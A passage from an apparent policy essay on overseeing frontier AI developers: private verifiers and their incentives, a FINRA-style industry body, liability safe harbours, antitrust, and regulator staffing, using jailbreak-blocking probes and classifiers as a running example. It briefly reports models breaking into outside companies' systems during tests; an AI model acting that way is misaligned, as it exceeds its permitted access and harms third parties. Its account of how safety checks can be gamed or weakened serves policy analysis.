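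Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage experiments, including audits carried out by AI systems. Competition could also help the first developer that wants to use probes. If its verifier knows only text classifiers, the developer can switch to one that has learnt to test probes, and the chance to win that business gives verifiers a reason to learn.

The same competition makes it expensive for a verifier to reject a method. Suppose four developers use probes, share a verifier and each pay it $5 million a year. If the verifier rejects probes and all four leave, it loses $20 million a year. If it approves inadequate probes, it loses its licence only if the commission discovers the mistake and finds the verifier negligent. With a 5% chance of that and a licence worth $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so a verifier that cared only about money would approve the probes.

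Competition would therefore probably speed up the approval of methods that developers already want. It would do less to promote a much safer but more expensive safeguard, because no developer would choose a verifier that required it. Ball's answer is that reputation would matter, since corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, may value a respected certificate. But those customers can't easily tell how well a biological-weapons filter works, and the victims if it failed would mostly be other people.

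Under Ball's main safeguard, the commission could revoke a verifier's licence if its poor oversight of one developer led to a major harm. Every developer the verifier had certified would then lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax.

Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt with so few developers, because revoking the licence in the example would remove protection from four of the seven at once, and officials might hesitate to do that. Also, if every verifier had approved probes, none would stand out as lax, even if the probes were very bad.

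Ball also suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules deal with personal conflicts of interest, but developers could still pick the most lenient verifier. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its June policy framework and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

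ARI goes further, proposing that developers pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs and that verifiers rotate. In the final phase of its plan, each developer would have two verifiers for every type of risk, one of them chosen by the government. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, at a level suited to the size of the market.

Such a cap limits how many verifiers can compete. If the cap were 25%, a verifier with no other income would need at least four clients paying equal fees. Seven developers with one verifier each could support only one such firm. With two verifiers each, there would be 14 contracts, enough for three firms.

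### Should approval protect a developer from lawsuits?

A user who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon is misusing it, so Ball's protection would cover the kind of misuse that probes and classifiers are meant to prevent. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first real safety standards by deciding unusual cases one at a time.

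The comparison is limited because a phone company doesn't usually screen calls for fraud, whereas a frontier developer can screen requests and chooses how well to do it. Ball allows for a narrower version, in which full protection would stop at a certain number of deaths or at, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection. This would preserve more of the developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

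ARI rejects all of these versions. Under its plan, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Verifiers would also lose any protection of their own once the public relied mainly on their work. Anthropic likewise opposes legal protection for developers that comply with a federal regime. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors", a weaker position that would still allow limited ones. The company had earlier backed the Illinois immunity bill.

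The disagreement arises partly because Ball's system is voluntary, so it has to give developers an incentive to take part, whereas ARI's is mandatory.

ARI's position would still allow a list of accepted methods. The regulator could treat probes as meeting its own standard and promise not to penalise developers for using them, while victims could still sue. Developers would get less certainty than Ball offers, but a company that knew its probes were failing couldn't use the list as a defence against the people it had harmed.

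### An association of developers

The usual model for an industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would fund it, a federal agency would oversee it and could veto its rules, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. It could pay market salaries and hire people with security clearances.

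Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, makes the most detailed case for this design. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas thinks a nonprofit board would be better protected from politics. Developers would also want the body to scrutinise their rivals. In the example, the three companies with classifiers would have a strong reason to look for flaws in the probes used by the other four. That check would disappear if all seven companies switched to probes.

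Thomas would give independent members a majority of the board. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, so industry members voting together would need only two public members to pass a rule. The independent members would have to be willing to disagree with people who know much more about the technology.

An association may also write one set of rules and then write no more. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. For a safe harbour, the agency could order the association to review probes within 120 days and do the review itself if the association missed the deadline.

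By July the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). In September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

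According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language account of that report, the White House plan had stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. They didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and some people feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors.

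Without a supervisor, such a body would have the expertise Thomas wants but few of the checks. If its founders all used probes, they could make probes the standard for companies that had no vote. In a related criticism of Google's plan, Tech Policy Press says the company is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem". A founder can influence the outcome by choosing which risks the body tests for, even if every test is fair.

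### What the developers ask for

The developers' documents differ most on what should happen when the government disagrees with a developer. OpenAI's June blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release. CAISI could recommend a mitigation but not block a model. If CAISI advised a developer to keep its classifier, the developer could refuse, as long as it published the findings and its response.

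Anthropic's June framework includes options for letting an agency fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. But one optional limit would let the agency act only if the developer's report or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was inadequate. If an evaluator had properly examined the probes and approved them, the agency's own contrary test might not be enough. Anthropic would also like government to be able to do the independent evaluator's job, which could solve this problem if the law gave the government's evaluation the same weight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that can block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

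By September, after models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, the emphasis had shifted to what the industry could do itself. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks and prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", meaning a way for developers to slow down together.

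In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. He also wanted work on the standards to begin "with or without government support". Voluntary standards could fill a gap while Congress debates. But companies would then have invested in them, and legislators might find it easier to adopt them than to write their own.

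### When competitors agree on a safeguard

Joint adoption can make everyone safer. If all seven developers agree to run both probes and classifiers, none loses customers to a laxer rival. They can also share the cost of tests and warn one another about new jailbreaks.

But competitors can also agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. An agreement among AI developers to drop their classifiers on the same day could raise a similar problem, even if they called it a safety standard. So could a standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet, or an agreement to delay new models.

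*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would help a developer warn its rivals about a jailbreak, but it wouldn't obviously cover an agreement on which safeguard to use. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination more generally. He suggests that, until it does, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement protected from antitrust claims.

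Any exemption should cover agreements on a minimum level of protection and leave each company free to exceed it. A public list of accepted methods also reduces the need for such agreements, because each developer can send its own evidence to the regulator and adopt probes once the regulator accepts them, without discussing its plans with competitors.

### What a regulator needs in order to disagree

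Suppose four developers report that their probes let through 2% of attacks, but the regulator suspects that the true figure is 5%, above the 3% it allows. The regulator needs its own staff, access, tests and legal powers to act on that suspicion.

**Staff.** In 2026 the EU's AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety, or about five for each of seven developers if they did nothing else. The available British and American figures are older. Britain started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. At Thomas's price, $10 million would pay for ten engineers. According to 李, some of the people planning the companies' new standards body doubt that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models.

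A levy of 0.1% on developers' revenue could pay for the engineers. Five engineers for each of seven developers would cost about $35 million a year at market rates, which the levy would raise if each developer had revenue of $5 billion. Changing pay rules would be harder than raising the money, though OpenAI supports special hiring powers for CAISI, and Ball concedes that the British and American institutes have recruited able people despite the obstacles.

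**Access and tests.** Anthropic proposes giving independent evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to a developer's most capable models. A regulator would need at least that much access to run the paired test of probes and a classifier. It should run some of the tests itself, even if private verifiers run most of them. ARI proposes that the government always conduct a share of the examinations for each type of risk, so that officials keep their skills and can check the verifiers' results.

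A regulator should be able to refuse or withdraw acceptance of a method based on its own test results. Without that power, even excellent tests would only let it embarrass a developer. It should publish its reasons, and developers should have a quick appeal to a court, because the regulator may be wrong and the four developers may know something it missed.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens while the regulator is reviewing a method. OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so an underfunded regulator would approve methods by default. ARI would halt further development or deployment while anyone disputed whether a mitigation was adequate. That would protect the public but make trying a new safeguard so risky that developers might never leave the old one. When a developer is only replacing one safeguard with another, a provisional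 trial with the classifier still running would avoid both problems, as long as the classifier still meets the objective.
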